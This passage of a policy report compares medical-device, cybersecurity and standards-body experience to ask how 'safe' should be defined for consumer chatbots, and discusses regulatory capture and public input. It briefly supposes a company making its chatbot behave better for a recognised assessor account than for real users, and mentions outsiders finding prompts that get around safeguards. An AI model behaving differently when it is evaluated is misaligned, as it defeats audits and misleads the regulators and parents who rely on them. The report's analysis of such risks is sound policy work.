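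The fifteen-year-old's chatbot resembles the versions that worried the committee most. A minor can use it without a prescription or a clinician's supervision, and it will discuss any kind of distress. But it was outside the meeting's scope because its maker does not claim to treat anyone.

Members of the public disagreed about whether that boundary makes sense. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the wellness app Ash, argued that well-designed products of this kind are low-risk and that FDA rules already deal with the main dangers. Diana Zuckerman, head of the research group NCHR, replied in effect that the two categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Her point is hard to answer under the present rules, because a company's marketing stays the same when a user's condition changes. Sneha Dave of the group Generation Patient urged the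 FDA to regulate AI companions as devices.

The minutes include no figure for how many crises an approved chatbot might miss. That omission is understandable because the committee's task was to advise on evidence. But even for a product clearly within the FDA's authority, the threshold was left for the agency and a manufacturer to negotiate later.

### The breast implants that passed

Europe relies more on private assessors. The maker of a riskier device appoints and pays a notified body, an organisation authorised to check that devices meet EU rules. Narayanan and colleagues report that one of these bodies, the British standards body BSI, charges about $280 an hour to audit a company's quality management and $480 to review technical documents. Companies would pay California's independent verification organisations in a similar way.

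The worst known failure of this arrangement involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial-grade silicone, which cost a seventh as much as medical grade (Medical Xpress, *Breast implant victims win payout from German safety body*, 2017). More than 400,000 women worldwide may have received PIP implants (Medical Xpress, 2012).

The French regulator banned the implants on 30 March 2010, when about 30,000 women in France had them. By December 2012, it had counted 5,048 women with at least one implant failure, or about one in six (ANSM, 2013). It also counted 14,990 who had had implants removed since 2001, many as a precaution. The EU scientific committee SCENIHR advised removing ruptured implants but found no convincing reason to remove intact ones routinely (*Safety of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) Silicone Breast Implants (2013 update)*,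 2014).

PIP's notified body was the German company TÜV Rheinland, whose *PIP breast implants* (2023) states that the company never tested the implants. It certified PIP's quality management system, as EU law required for this type of product. PIP showed the company's auditors complete documents describing the approved gel. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, was sentenced to four years in prison for fraud.

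Patients argued that TÜV Rheinland should have looked beyond those documents. In Germany, a patient named Schmitt claimed €40,000, arguing that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the unapproved silicone, according to Brick Court Chambers. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to inspect without warning, examine devices or check business records, but had to act when evidence suggested that a device might break the rules. German courts have dismissed patients' claims in more than 240 decisions.

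French courts have ruled both for and against TÜV Rheinland. One cleared the company in 2015, but France's highest court of appeal ordered a retrial in 2018 (Hielard and Taix, 2018). In the meantime, another court had ordered it to make provisional payments of €3,000 each to 20,000 women, €60 million in all. In 2021 appeal judges ruled for more than 13,000 women, finding an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of approved gel PIP had bought and the number of implants it had made (DW, *PIP breast implants*, 2021). A Paris court rejected many other claims that May, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021). In a later case, a court awarded more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs (Implant Register, *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros*, 2024).

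TÜV Rheinland certified PIP for years without detecting its fraud. The German courts concluded that it had done everything the law required, while the French judges concluded that it had missed a problem that simple arithmetic would have revealed. PIP paid for the assessments, not the women who would have wanted TÜV Rheinland to look further, so the company had little reason to do more than the law required. The case does not prove that it went easy on PIP to keep a paying customer.

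A certificate under EN 18286 would have the same weakness, because it covers the company's quality management system and not the product. Testing a chatbot would be much easier than testing PIP's implants, since an assessor could open an ordinary account and run a thousand conversations without visiting a factory. But a company that recognised the account could make its chatbot behave better for the assessor than for a teenager.

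### What the reform cost

The European Commission responded with a recommendation to notified bodies on unannounced audits, for which it said there was no established practice. The EU then replaced its device laws. Mezher (2017) wrote in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the PIP case had heavily influenced the revision. The new Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, required unannounced audits at least once every five years and added product tests to them.

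Stricter assessment took longer to arrange than legislators had planned. The EU postponed the regulation from May 2020 to May 2021 because of the pandemic. Notified bodies then lacked the capacity to reassess all the older devices in time, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadline for many of them to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, which is up to 18 years after France banned PIP's implants.

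Without the extensions, hospitals might have lost useful devices whose makers were still waiting for an assessor. The extensions also show the danger of requiring audits before there are enough qualified auditors. California could have the same problem when its first child safety audits are due in 2029.

### Approving changes in advance

Chatbots change far more often than implants. The American system traditionally handles new versions of a device by comparing them with old ones, and a manufacturer can get faster approval if the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. Narayanan and colleagues explain that this can make sense because the dangers of a conventional device usually come from known features, such as an electric current above a certain strength. A new model without new dangerous features therefore probably has no new dangers.

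Even with ordinary devices, small changes can add up until the latest version has little in common with the one somebody tested. Narayanan and colleagues call this "predicate creep". The problem is worse for AI, because nobody can reliably predict how a change in training data or model size will affect a system's behaviour. A system may also behave differently in a new setting, though its maker has changed nothing.

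The FDA's alternative is the predetermined change control plan, which its staff presented to the advisory committee as a framework for managing future algorithm updates. The manufacturer describes which changes it expects to make, how it will test them, what results they must achieve and how the changes could affect safety. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again if it follows the plan.

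Suppose the FDA approved a therapy chatbot whose crisis detector missed 5 of 100 test crises. The approved plan for updates might let the company retrain the detector monthly and release each new version immediately, as long as it missed no more than five test crises and wrongly flagged no more than 1% of ordinary conversations. The company would need a new review before the chatbot could start diagnosing bipolar disorder, because that would change its intended use.

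Under such a plan, the manufacturer must write down a threshold before it knows the result, and a public agency must accept or reject it. A company's own rulebook does not provide this protection.

The plan protects patients only from changes its tests can detect. Later versions of ChatGPT gave inappropriate answers to some medical questions that GPT-3.5 had handled well. A company that replaced the underlying model would therefore need to repeat all its safety tests, not just those for the part it meant to improve.

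Speakers at the FDA meeting disagreed about who should do this work. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team built the therapy chatbot Therabot, thought developers should keep testing their own systems while the FDA audited the process. Leo Celi and a colleague at MIT wanted the FDA to require access for independent researchers, clinicians and patients, so they could simulate crises themselves. Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could evaluate constantly changing systems. After PIP, the case for outside access is strong, because an auditor who sees only the developer's process has to trust the developer's records.

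### Products with no single purpose

Several parts of the device system would suit consumer chatbots: more scrutiny for greater risks, design changes to reduce risk before relying on warnings, and a duty to look for harm after release. Companies would not have to wait for the FDA, since ISO 14971 allows makers of other products to use its process.

The standard would also cover the teenager's conversation. The FDA's legal definition starts from what a company intends, but a risk analysis under ISO 14971 has to include misuse that the company can reasonably foresee. OpenAI has estimated what share of its users show signs of planning suicide, so it could hardly call talk of suicide unforeseeable.

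The comparison with medical devices fails when the maker has to weigh risks against benefits. A chatbot that treats depression has benefits and risks for the same group of patients, and a trial can measure both. A general chatbot helps millions of people with homework and letters, while the gravest risks fall on a small number of people in distress. A company that added up all the benefits and harms could conclude that helping enough people with their essays outweighs a death.

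Device makers can often avoid this by narrowing the intended use or excluding patients who would be in danger. A general chatbot often can't tell who those people are. ISO 14971 also leaves others to decide whether to use a device on a particular patient, and notes that some of these decisions need a qualified practitioner who knows the patient's health. No such practitioner is involved when a fifteen-year-old opens a free chatbot app.

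Regulators could avoid some of these problems by setting rules for a situation instead of a whole product. For example, they could limit how often any chatbot may miss a user's statement that they want to die, whether the user came for therapy or for help with algebra. The people at risk would be the same people the rule was meant to help, and testers could measure the failures. But a rule for one situation would not cover a harm such as dependence, which can grow over months of conversations that each look harmless.

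## What do cybersecurity standards show?

Like other software, chatbots can change every month, and some of their users try to make them fail. Security specialists have written standards under those conditions for decades. They have relied on private contracts, a government agency's judgement, open competitions and short laws, with very different results.

### A private standard that contracts enforce

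Shops that take card payments have to protect their customers' card numbers. Each card company once had its own security rules, which frustrated shops that accepted several kinds of card. In September 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa set up a council to manage a single standard, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The five companies share ownership and control of the council equally, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Founding Members*.

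PCI DSS has 12 main requirements, such as encrypting card data, limiting who can see it and testing security regularly. The council writes the standard but cannot enforce it. The card companies enforce it through their contracts with banks, which have their own contracts with shops. A shop that doesn't comply may have to pay fines or stop taking cards.

Few shops could manage without taking cards, so losing that ability is a much stronger threat than a poor AILuminate grade. But the fines are modest. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025) cites industry sources that put them at $5,000 to $100,000 a month, or at most $1.2 million a year. The bank that supervises a shop also has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to keep the shop as a customer.

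In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010), the record of a 2009 hearing, the chairwoman complained that the council updated the standard only every two years and only with unanimous consent. Version 3.2.1 later stayed in force for more than five years, until March 2024, according to Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024).

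Only large merchants need an on-site audit. The rest fill in a questionnaire and have an outside company scan their website every three months. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) found that the longest questionnaire has 340 questions and that a scanner could verify the answers to only 31 of them.

They also tested the scanners by building a fake online shop with 35 security flaws, 29 of which an outside scanner could in principle detect, and ordering scans from six companies. After each scan, they fixed only what the company required, until it certified the shop. The table gives the results, with letters in place of the companies' names.

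| Scanner | Council approval | Price | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left in the certified shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| B | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| C and D, which share technology | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| E | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| F | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

All six companies certified a shop that still had serious flaws, and most did so after noticing some of them. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a strict scanner may lose customers, because shops pay in order to pass. The researchers withheld the companies' names partly because some of the companies forbid publishing benchmark results.

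A less intrusive scan of 1,203 real online shops found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. The researchers could not confirm that every shop was certified, but assumed most were because banks require it.

### Did the card standard reduce breaches?

The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, probably helped protect card data, but the evidence is weak. Hannaford Brothers, an American supermarket chain, learned on 27 February 2008 that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network, and it received its PCI DSS certificate the next day. The retailer Target was also considered compliant when criminals stole the details of 40 million cards from it in 2013.

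Robert Russo, who ran the council, told the 2009 hearing that the council had never found a breached company to be fully compliant at the time of the breach. He also said that a company could fall out of compliance almost as soon as it passed its assessment. Those two statements make the standard very hard to fault, because investigators who search a breached company's systems will usually find something the company had missed.

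Full compliance is also rare. Verizon, which assesses companies against PCI DSS, found that only 14.3% of those it checked in 2023 met every requirement between annual assessments, down from 55.4% in 2016. At the 2023 rate, if breaches struck companies at random, about six in seven would hit a non-compliant one. The sample seems to have been small, since Verizon's main percentages for 2023 are all consistent with a total of 63 companies, nine of them fully compliant.

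Yet the average company in 2023 lacked only 4.5% of the required controls. Companies that look careless when judged on full compliance can therefore look fairly diligent when judged on the average number of controls in place. Anyone who sets a pass mark for chatbots will have to choose between similar measures.

Two comparisons favour the standard. Prince (2010) reported in eWeek's *Verizon* that breached organisations were 50% less likely to be compliant than Verizon's ordinary clients. eWeek's *PCI-DSS Compliance Helps Prevent Data Breaches Despite IT Doubts* (2011) describes a vendor-sponsored survey in which 64% of compliant organisations reported no breach of card data in two years, compared with 38% of the others. But a company with a capable security team is more likely both to comply and to keep criminals out, so neither comparison can show how much the standard itself contributed.

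Park and Hastings examined whether tougher sanctions produce more compliance. They gave PCI DSS a success rate of 32% and HIPAA, the American health privacy law, 92%. The PCI DSS figure comes from Verizon's checks. For HIPAA, they divided 22 penalties by the estimated 2.5 to 3 million organisations the law covers, multiplied by 10,000 and subtracted the result from one. By that method, a law that nobody enforced would score 100%, so the comparison cannot support their conclusion about sanctions.

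Redesigning payment cards led to one of the clearest reductions in fraud discussed at the hearing. Yvette Clarke, the chairwoman, said that British losses on transactions fell from £219 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007 after banks introduced cards with chips. Criminals responded by using British cards in countries that had not adopted chips, and counterfeit fraud against British customers rose by 46% overall.

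The card companies have a financial reason to want a standard that works, because American cardholders normally pay nothing for fraudulent purchases and the losses fall on banks, shops and the card companies themselves. But Bennie Thompson, who chaired the full committee, suspected the card companies of caring more about moving those costs onto others than about reducing them. A chatbot company's incentives are worse, because a teenager who becomes dependent on its product may use it more, and the company loses no money unless somebody sues.

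After two decades, nobody can say with confidence how many breaches PCI DSS has prevented. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Narayanan and colleagues' report, recommends checking regularly whether standards work. It also recommends test facilities to monitor AI standards. Regular checks would be much easier if researchers collected figures on harm before a standard took effect.

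### How a suspect algorithm passed review

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security standards for federal agencies, and many companies around the world adopt them. In 2006 it recommended several random number generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG. Computers use these generators to make secret keys. Anyone who can predict a generator's output can work out the keys and read the messages they protect.

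NIST acknowledged in conference slides (2014) that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the algorithm. The NSA knew more about cryptography than NIST did, but it also intercepts foreign communications, so it stood to gain from a weakness that only it could use.

Dual_EC_DRBG depended on two fixed values printed in the standard. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose those values could have known a secret relationship between them and used it to predict the output. They could not show that anyone had done so. NIST left the algorithm in its standard for another six years, and the company RSA Security made it the default in one of its products, according to Threatpost.

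In September 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden suggested that the weakness was deliberate. NIST then told people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, reopened the standard for public comment and later removed the algorithm from it.

NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology had a group of outside experts examine what went wrong, and it reported in July 2014. According to a NIST notice, the committee found that "several shortcomings and procedural weaknesses" had let the algorithm into the standard, although cryptographers had already raised concerns about it. The Register (2014) reported that one shortcoming was a lack of qualified staff. The committee wanted NIST to hire more cryptographers and consult academics and security companies. NIST could still ask for the NSA's advice, but it needed enough expertise, in-house or from outside cryptographers,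 to judge that advice and reject it if necessary.

NIST could hardly have stopped consulting the NSA entirely, because US law directs it to consult other agencies. In February 2014, it published a draft of a new process for developing cryptographic standards and, as Dark Reading reported, took public comments until April. In the final version, finished in 2016, NIST commits to openness, transparency and a balance of interests.

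Ron Rivest of MIT, one of the experts, thought the direct damage might be small because few people may have used the algorithm, but he thought the damage to NIST's credibility was considerable. The episode also shows that publishing a standard is not enough. Outsiders found the weakness within about a year by reading a public document, but nobody at NIST had to answer them. JTC 21's emergency measures, which postpone some public comments, carry a similar risk.

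### Open competitions and the withdrawal of HAWK

NIST had already used a more open method, a public competition, to choose its best-known cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which it adopted in 2001. In these competitions, NIST announces its requirements, including how strong a design must be, and anyone may enter. Entrants publish their full designs. Other researchers, including rival teams, then spend years trying to break them, and NIST drops the weaker candidates after each round.

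A competition makes it harder for one organisation to insert a hidden weakness, because its rivals have a strong reason to look for one. It also exposes honest mistakes. In an earlier NIST competition, researchers completely broke a candidate called SIKE in an hour on a laptop.

HAWK, a more recent example, is a digital signature scheme, which proves that a message or website is authentic. Its designers wanted it to withstand future quantum computers. The team included Leo Ducas, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK entered a competition that NIST opened in 2022 and survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

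In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a cryptographic scheme. The company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised the work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. HAWK's larger keys were still impractical to break, but the designers would have had to double the key size to restore the intended strength, which would have removed much of the scheme's appeal.

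Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about the result in June. After confirming the main result, they withdrew HAWK on 29 July, the day after the announcement (The Hacker News, 2026). Anthropic sells AI models, so it had an obvious interest in an impressive result. The designers' confirmation is strong evidence because it went against their own interest.

Human reviewers had missed the weakness for two years, but the competition worked as intended because the flaw was found before anyone had put HAWK into a product. An AI model may need only a week to break a design that has withstood years of expert review, so standards bodies will have to consider who has attacked a candidate and with what tools, as well as for how long.

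Anyone could easily check Anthropic's attack by running it to see whether it worked. Even in cryptography, results can't always be checked this way. The same model improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, and two researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence that the method was correct.

### How three British rules became law

Many security failures in homes have simple causes. Some makers of internet-connected cameras, televisions and toys gave every unit the same password, so an attacker who learned that password could get into thousands of them.

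In 2018 the British government published a voluntary code of practice with 13 guidelines for consumer internet-connected products. The government preferred to let the industry regulate itself, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, but came to doubt that enough companies were following the code. The UK also led work on an international version, which the European standards body ETSI published in 2020 as EN 303 645. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022. Ministers signed the detailed regulations on 14 September 2023, and the regulations took effect on 29 April 2024, according to the trade association techUK's *The PSTI Act for Consumer IOT*.

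The regulations contain just three requirements:

- a maker may not give its products a universal default password;
- it must tell people how to report security problems;
- it must state the minimum period for which it will provide security updates.

These correspond to only four provisions of EN 303 645, according to a leaflet from the standards body BSI (2024). Similarly, Minnesota had earlier written into law a single requirement of the card standard PCI DSS, on storing sensitive card data (Graves, 2008, *Minnesota's PCI Law*).

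The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's technical authority, judged that the code's top three principles would make the most fundamental difference to security, according to a presentation published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The government's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* reports a survey in which manufacturers generally found the rules straightforward to follow, except for the one about updates. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that criminals now break into fewer devices.

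Makers declare their own compliance, and the Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the rules. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of global turnover, plus £20,000 a day for a continuing breach, according to Privacy World (2024). Self-declaration is less risky here than it would be for a breast implant, because an inspector can find a universal password by buying two of the same camera.

The law leaves a lot out. For example, it requires makers to state how long they will provide updates, but sets no minimum period. Moving from the voluntary code to binding rules also took more than five years, even though hardly anyone defended universal passwords.

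### The American label

The United States chose a voluntary label, the U.S. Cyber Trust Mark. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the country's communications regulator, created the framework in March 2024. In December it chose UL Solutions, a large testing company, to lead the private organisations that would run the scheme, according to *FCC Announces Administrators for IoT Cybersecurity Labeling Program* (2024), a note by the law firm Wiley.

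The FCC paused the programme in June 2025 because of concerns about UL's joint venture with a Chinese company and its test sites in China. UL stepped down on 19 December, as Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026) reported. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, had disputed the investigation, arguing that the FCC could simply require UL to test outside China, according to Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026).

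The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) named the industry group as the scheme's new lead administrator on 13 April. In its press release that day, the FCC (2026) said it looked forward to finalising the scheme, which it had created more than two years earlier.

The dispute over who should run the tests stopped a programme whose purpose had wide support. While the dispute lasted, the scheme required nothing of device makers. The British law was less exposed to this problem because it applied to every maker and did not depend on a private administrator.

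### Failures that people can agree on

Public attempts to find flaws, a short mandatory baseline and clear sanctions all helped in cybersecurity, and each could help with chatbots. But they work best when people agree on what counts as a failure.

HAWK's designers had made a specific claim about the scheme's strength, so they accepted a result that contradicted it, even though this ended their candidacy. A researcher who showed a chatbot company an affectionate reply to a lonely teenager would have no such claim to test. The company could call the reply good care, and even clinicians disagree about such cases.

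A single successful attack is also stronger evidence against a cipher than against a chatbot. Attackers can reuse a practical method of breaking a cipher, so one demonstration is enough to reject the design. One terrible conversation shows that a chatbot can fail, but it is little evidence of how often it does. With a billion users, even a very good chatbot will produce some terrible conversations. People who publicly attack a chatbot therefore have to measure its failure rate, and somebody must decide beforehand what rate is too high, just as NIST sets the required strength for a competition in advance.

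The attackers may also differ from the people at risk. Skilled outsiders are good at finding prompts that get around a safeguard, and they could replay a four-hundred-message conversation about suicide if companies allowed it. But they would struggle to reproduce a teenager's growing dependence over six months. Studying that harm requires evidence from real users, and the companies hold most of it.

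A mandatory baseline can avoid some of these disputes by starting with conduct that almost nobody defends. A baseline for chatbots might forbid them to claim to be licensed therapists, require them to give a crisis contact when a user says plainly that they want to die, and require companies to publish an address for reporting dangerous conversations. The American Psychological Association already asks for the first two, and the third copies the British device law. Legislators could adopt all three even while psychiatrists disagree about affectionate chatbots.

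Even this baseline would be harder to enforce than a ban on universal passwords. A camera maker either uses a universal password or doesn't, but a chatbot may omit the crisis contact two times out of 1,000. Regulators would have to specify how many omissions to allow and how to test for them. They could defend a strict limit here, since providing a crisis contact costs the company almost nothing and most people would want a suicidal teenager to receive one.

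Large fines suit rules of this kind. A fine of 4% of turnover for encouraging "excessive" dependence would be much riskier, because the company could not know in advance what counted as excessive and might cut off lonely teenagers to avoid the fine.

A short list carries the risk that companies will do only what it requires. Clarke said at the 2009 hearing that for millions of businesses, the card standards were "the ceiling and not the floor". A chatbot company that met all three rules might advertise its product as safe, and parents could reasonably assume that somebody had checked for dependence too.

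## Whose interests shape each definition, and who gets a say?

Even a baseline of three rules leaves something out, and whoever writes it chooses what. People who dislike the choice often blame capture. They are sometimes right, but "capture" covers several processes, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

### How rules come to serve an industry

In a classic 1971 account, the economist George Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). His examples were state truck-weight limits and occupational licences, both of which can keep competitors out.

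Engstrom (2013) points to the unequal stakes that companies and the public have in a rule. Suppose a testing rule would cost one chatbot company $20 million a year and be worth $1 a year to each of 50 million families. The families would gain more in total, but the company would hire lobbyists, while few families would write a letter.

Companies may also prefer weak rules to rules that exclude rivals. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this corrosive capture. They quote an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the railway regulator. Olney wrote that the regulator satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". A safety label that requires very little testing could satisfy demand for supervision of a chatbot company in the same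 way. Carpenter and Moss caution that the letter is evidence only of what a lawyer with a stake in the matter expected, not of how the regulator behaved.

In another account, officials who know less than the companies they regulate have to rely on what those companies tell them, even if everyone is honest. Public agencies can depend in the same way on an expert with a stake in the outcome, as NIST did on the NSA for Dual_EC_DRBG. Chatbot companies hold the conversation records that would show how often users come to harm.

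Rule-makers can also come to share an industry's outlook. If they often meet people from the industry and admire them, they may find it hard to imagine any other approach. For example, an official who has only heard safety discussed in terms of refusal rates may never think to ask how AI systems affect users' loneliness.

### Telling capture from ordinary influence

Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture far too readily, often just because an industry benefits from a rule. They would require three kinds of evidence:

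1. an account of the public interest that is definite enough for others to dispute;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
3. deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Defining the public interest is especially difficult for consumer AI, because people disagree about how much risk it allows. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests measuring it by the purposes set out in legislation. Even so, regulatory capture is very hard to prove. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* notes that even the editors' best example, American airline regulation in the 1970s, is open to dispute.

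Capture is also a matter of degree. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one. Under weak capture, the rule still helps the public, but less than it could. Moss and Carpenter believe that most regulatory systems are weakly captured and suspect that strong capture is much rarer.

For the European standards, the AI Act's concern with risks to people provides a measure of the public interest. Large companies reportedly wanted ISO/IEC 42001 adopted unchanged, which would have been the kind of shift the test describes, but the European Commission refused. Industry's large share of JTC 21 gives it other opportunities to cause such a shift, but doesn't show that one has occurred.

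The test for capture fits industry consortia badly because it requires a public purpose that someone has subverted, and no law specifies what the AILuminate benchmark must protect. Some companies deliberately kept their products out of its results, but that would be capture only if a public authority relied on the benchmark and left such gaps in place.

Clinicians are outside the regulated industry, but Carpenter and Moss accept that other interests can also capture a rule, and one of Stigler's own examples was occupational licensing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists health care among the entrenched groups whose economic interests AI may threaten, so psychologists have a motive to call chatbots unsafe. Carpenter and Moss argue that motive alone does not prove capture. The American Psychological Association has issued only non-binding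 advice, so there is no change in policy to attribute to psychologists' interests.

Academics who take their list of harms from companies' usage policies produce tests that suit those companies. But they chose to use those policies, and there is no evidence that a company set out to make them do so. A shared outlook explains their choice better than capture, which requires intent under Carpenter and Moss's definition.

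California's SB 1119 comes closest to meeting the test. The record shows that business groups asked for specific changes and that legislators made several of them. It is harder to say whether those changes went against the public interest. The final law can't serve as its own standard, and an earlier draft is a poor one because it may have been too strict or badly written. Carpenter and Moss also think capture is less likely when elected legislators weaken a rule than when an agency does it alone. Even if this was capture, it was probably weak, since the final law protects teenagers better than no law would.

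None of the five clearly meets the test, but this is only partly reassuring because proving intent usually requires letters, minutes or witnesses, and JTC 21's minutes are not public. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases.

### What researchers have found in AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts from government, universities and civil society. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most interviewees did not think US policy on such systems was already captured by the industry, though many worried about its influence. Interviewees mostly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, which was Stigler's main concern.

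The table lists the channels of influence that interviewees raised most often.

| Channel | Interviews, of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Publishing voluntary practices that become the starting point for laws |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding laboratories and supplying computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of training data while publicising good uses |
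| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to admired executives and engineers |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Whoever sets the agenda for a safety definition influences which harms anyone measures. One interviewee complained that companies treat demographic variety in AI-generated text and images as the "holy grail" of ethics, and that it is not even a sliver of the problems being created. Another said that companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds", where they have more data than their critics. Arguing at length over whether a chatbot passes 91% or 93% of a test leaves less time to ask why the test omits users' dependence on the chatbot.

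The sample was small and not random, and the counts show how many interviews a channel came up in, not how often it changed a rule. The interviews also took place before California passed its chatbot laws.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that companies were capturing regulators by overwhelming them with technical material. They studied 2,664 public comments to US federal agencies on 40 AI policy matters. Business comments contained less evidence than others, the opposite of what we would expect from this kind of capture. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. University comments cited research articles about eight times as often.

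Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. But trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal and government sources much more than the companies did. The study also could not count what companies said in private or withheld. Companies' selective use of information came up in nine of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, while the danger of officials receiving too much information came up in only one. Together, the two studies suggest that a chatbot company gains more of its advantage from withholding records than from citing papers.

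In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) list 27 patterns of corporate capture and report finding 249 instances of them in 100 news articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. The most common patterns were promoting narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" and evading existing laws or interpreting them contentiously.

Much of the contrast with Wei's interviewees comes from the definition. Birhane counts an executive's claim that regulation stifles innovation as an instance, but Carpenter and Moss would treat it as at most an attempt, and somebody would still have to link it to a change in a rule. News articles also over-represent what journalists find newsworthy. The 249 instances are better evidence of how companies try to influence policy than of how often they succeed.

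### Independence without a mandate

People are not obliged to accept a definition of "safe" just because it is free of commercial influence. A professor with no industry funding might decide that one unsafe reply in 200 long conversations is acceptable, even though no parent asked the professor to make that decision.

The five sources compare as follows on input legitimacy (who had a say) and output legitimacy (whether the rule works).

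| Source | Who decides | Who is missing | Evidence that users come to less harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal standards bodies | National bodies, after public comment | Consumer groups may speak but have no vote | None yet; the first AI Act standard took legal effect in October 2026 |
| Industry consortia | A working group open to volunteers | AILuminate's group lists no children's or consumer organisations | Scores on test prompts, which do not measure harm to users |
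| Clinical societies | Expert panels | The APA's panel lists no patients or parents | Experience with patients, but no proof that clinicians' ratings predict harm |
| Legislators and regulators | Elected politicians and the agencies they empower | Teenagers, though their parents can vote | None yet for SB 1119, most of whose duties start in July 2027 |
| Academic benchmarks | Authors and peer reviewers | Almost everyone else | Rankings that often disagree, with no established link to harm |

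Legislators have by far the best claim to authority based on public input. Nobody can yet show that their definition of "safe" works, so a body that asks people to obey its definition because it works is asking them to trust it before there is evidence that it does.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) draws on the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that people who disagree about principles may still accept the result of a fair procedure, one that gives no side an arbitrary advantage. This approach suits disputes that better evidence might never settle, such as whether an isolated teenager should have an affectionate chatbot.

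However, legislators do not always use their mandate. California's legislators did not set an acceptable failure rate, so the private assessors under SB 813 may end up choosing one, although voters cannot hold them responsible.

### Asking the public directly

Some organisations have sought a kind of public mandate by asking people what they want. In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, which organises public input on AI, asked a demographically representative sample of 1,000 Americans what mattered most in making AI safe for the public. The project's *AI Risk Prioritization* reports that the top answer was to avoid relying too much on systems that people, including researchers, do not fully understand. Participants ranked good governance above any single risk, and they ranked worries about overbearing regulation lowest.

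OpenAI had agreed to respond to the findings, which included a recommendation to create tests for over-reliance. At a follow-up meeting, participants worried about people trusting unreliable answers and losing the habit of critical thinking. AILuminate's list of hazards includes neither this kind of over-reliance nor emotional reliance, so it would have been worth asking the public before writing the list.

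The Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic went further and trained a model on the public's answers. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, and excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on one another's statements. The researchers removed duplicate, irrelevant and offensive statements, which left 275.

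A simple majority could have overruled a large minority every time. The researchers instead used the voting patterns to sort participants into two opinion groups, and scored each statement by multiplying the two rates of agreement:

score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one support a statement. The groups were split about 65 to 35, so about 72% of all participants would support it. But its score would be 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285, far below the 0.723 needed for inclusion.

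*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula addresses this problem when a minority is large enough to appear as a group in the data. Parents bereaved by suicide would be too few to form such a group, so they could lose every vote. Teenagers couldn't vote because the sample included only adults.

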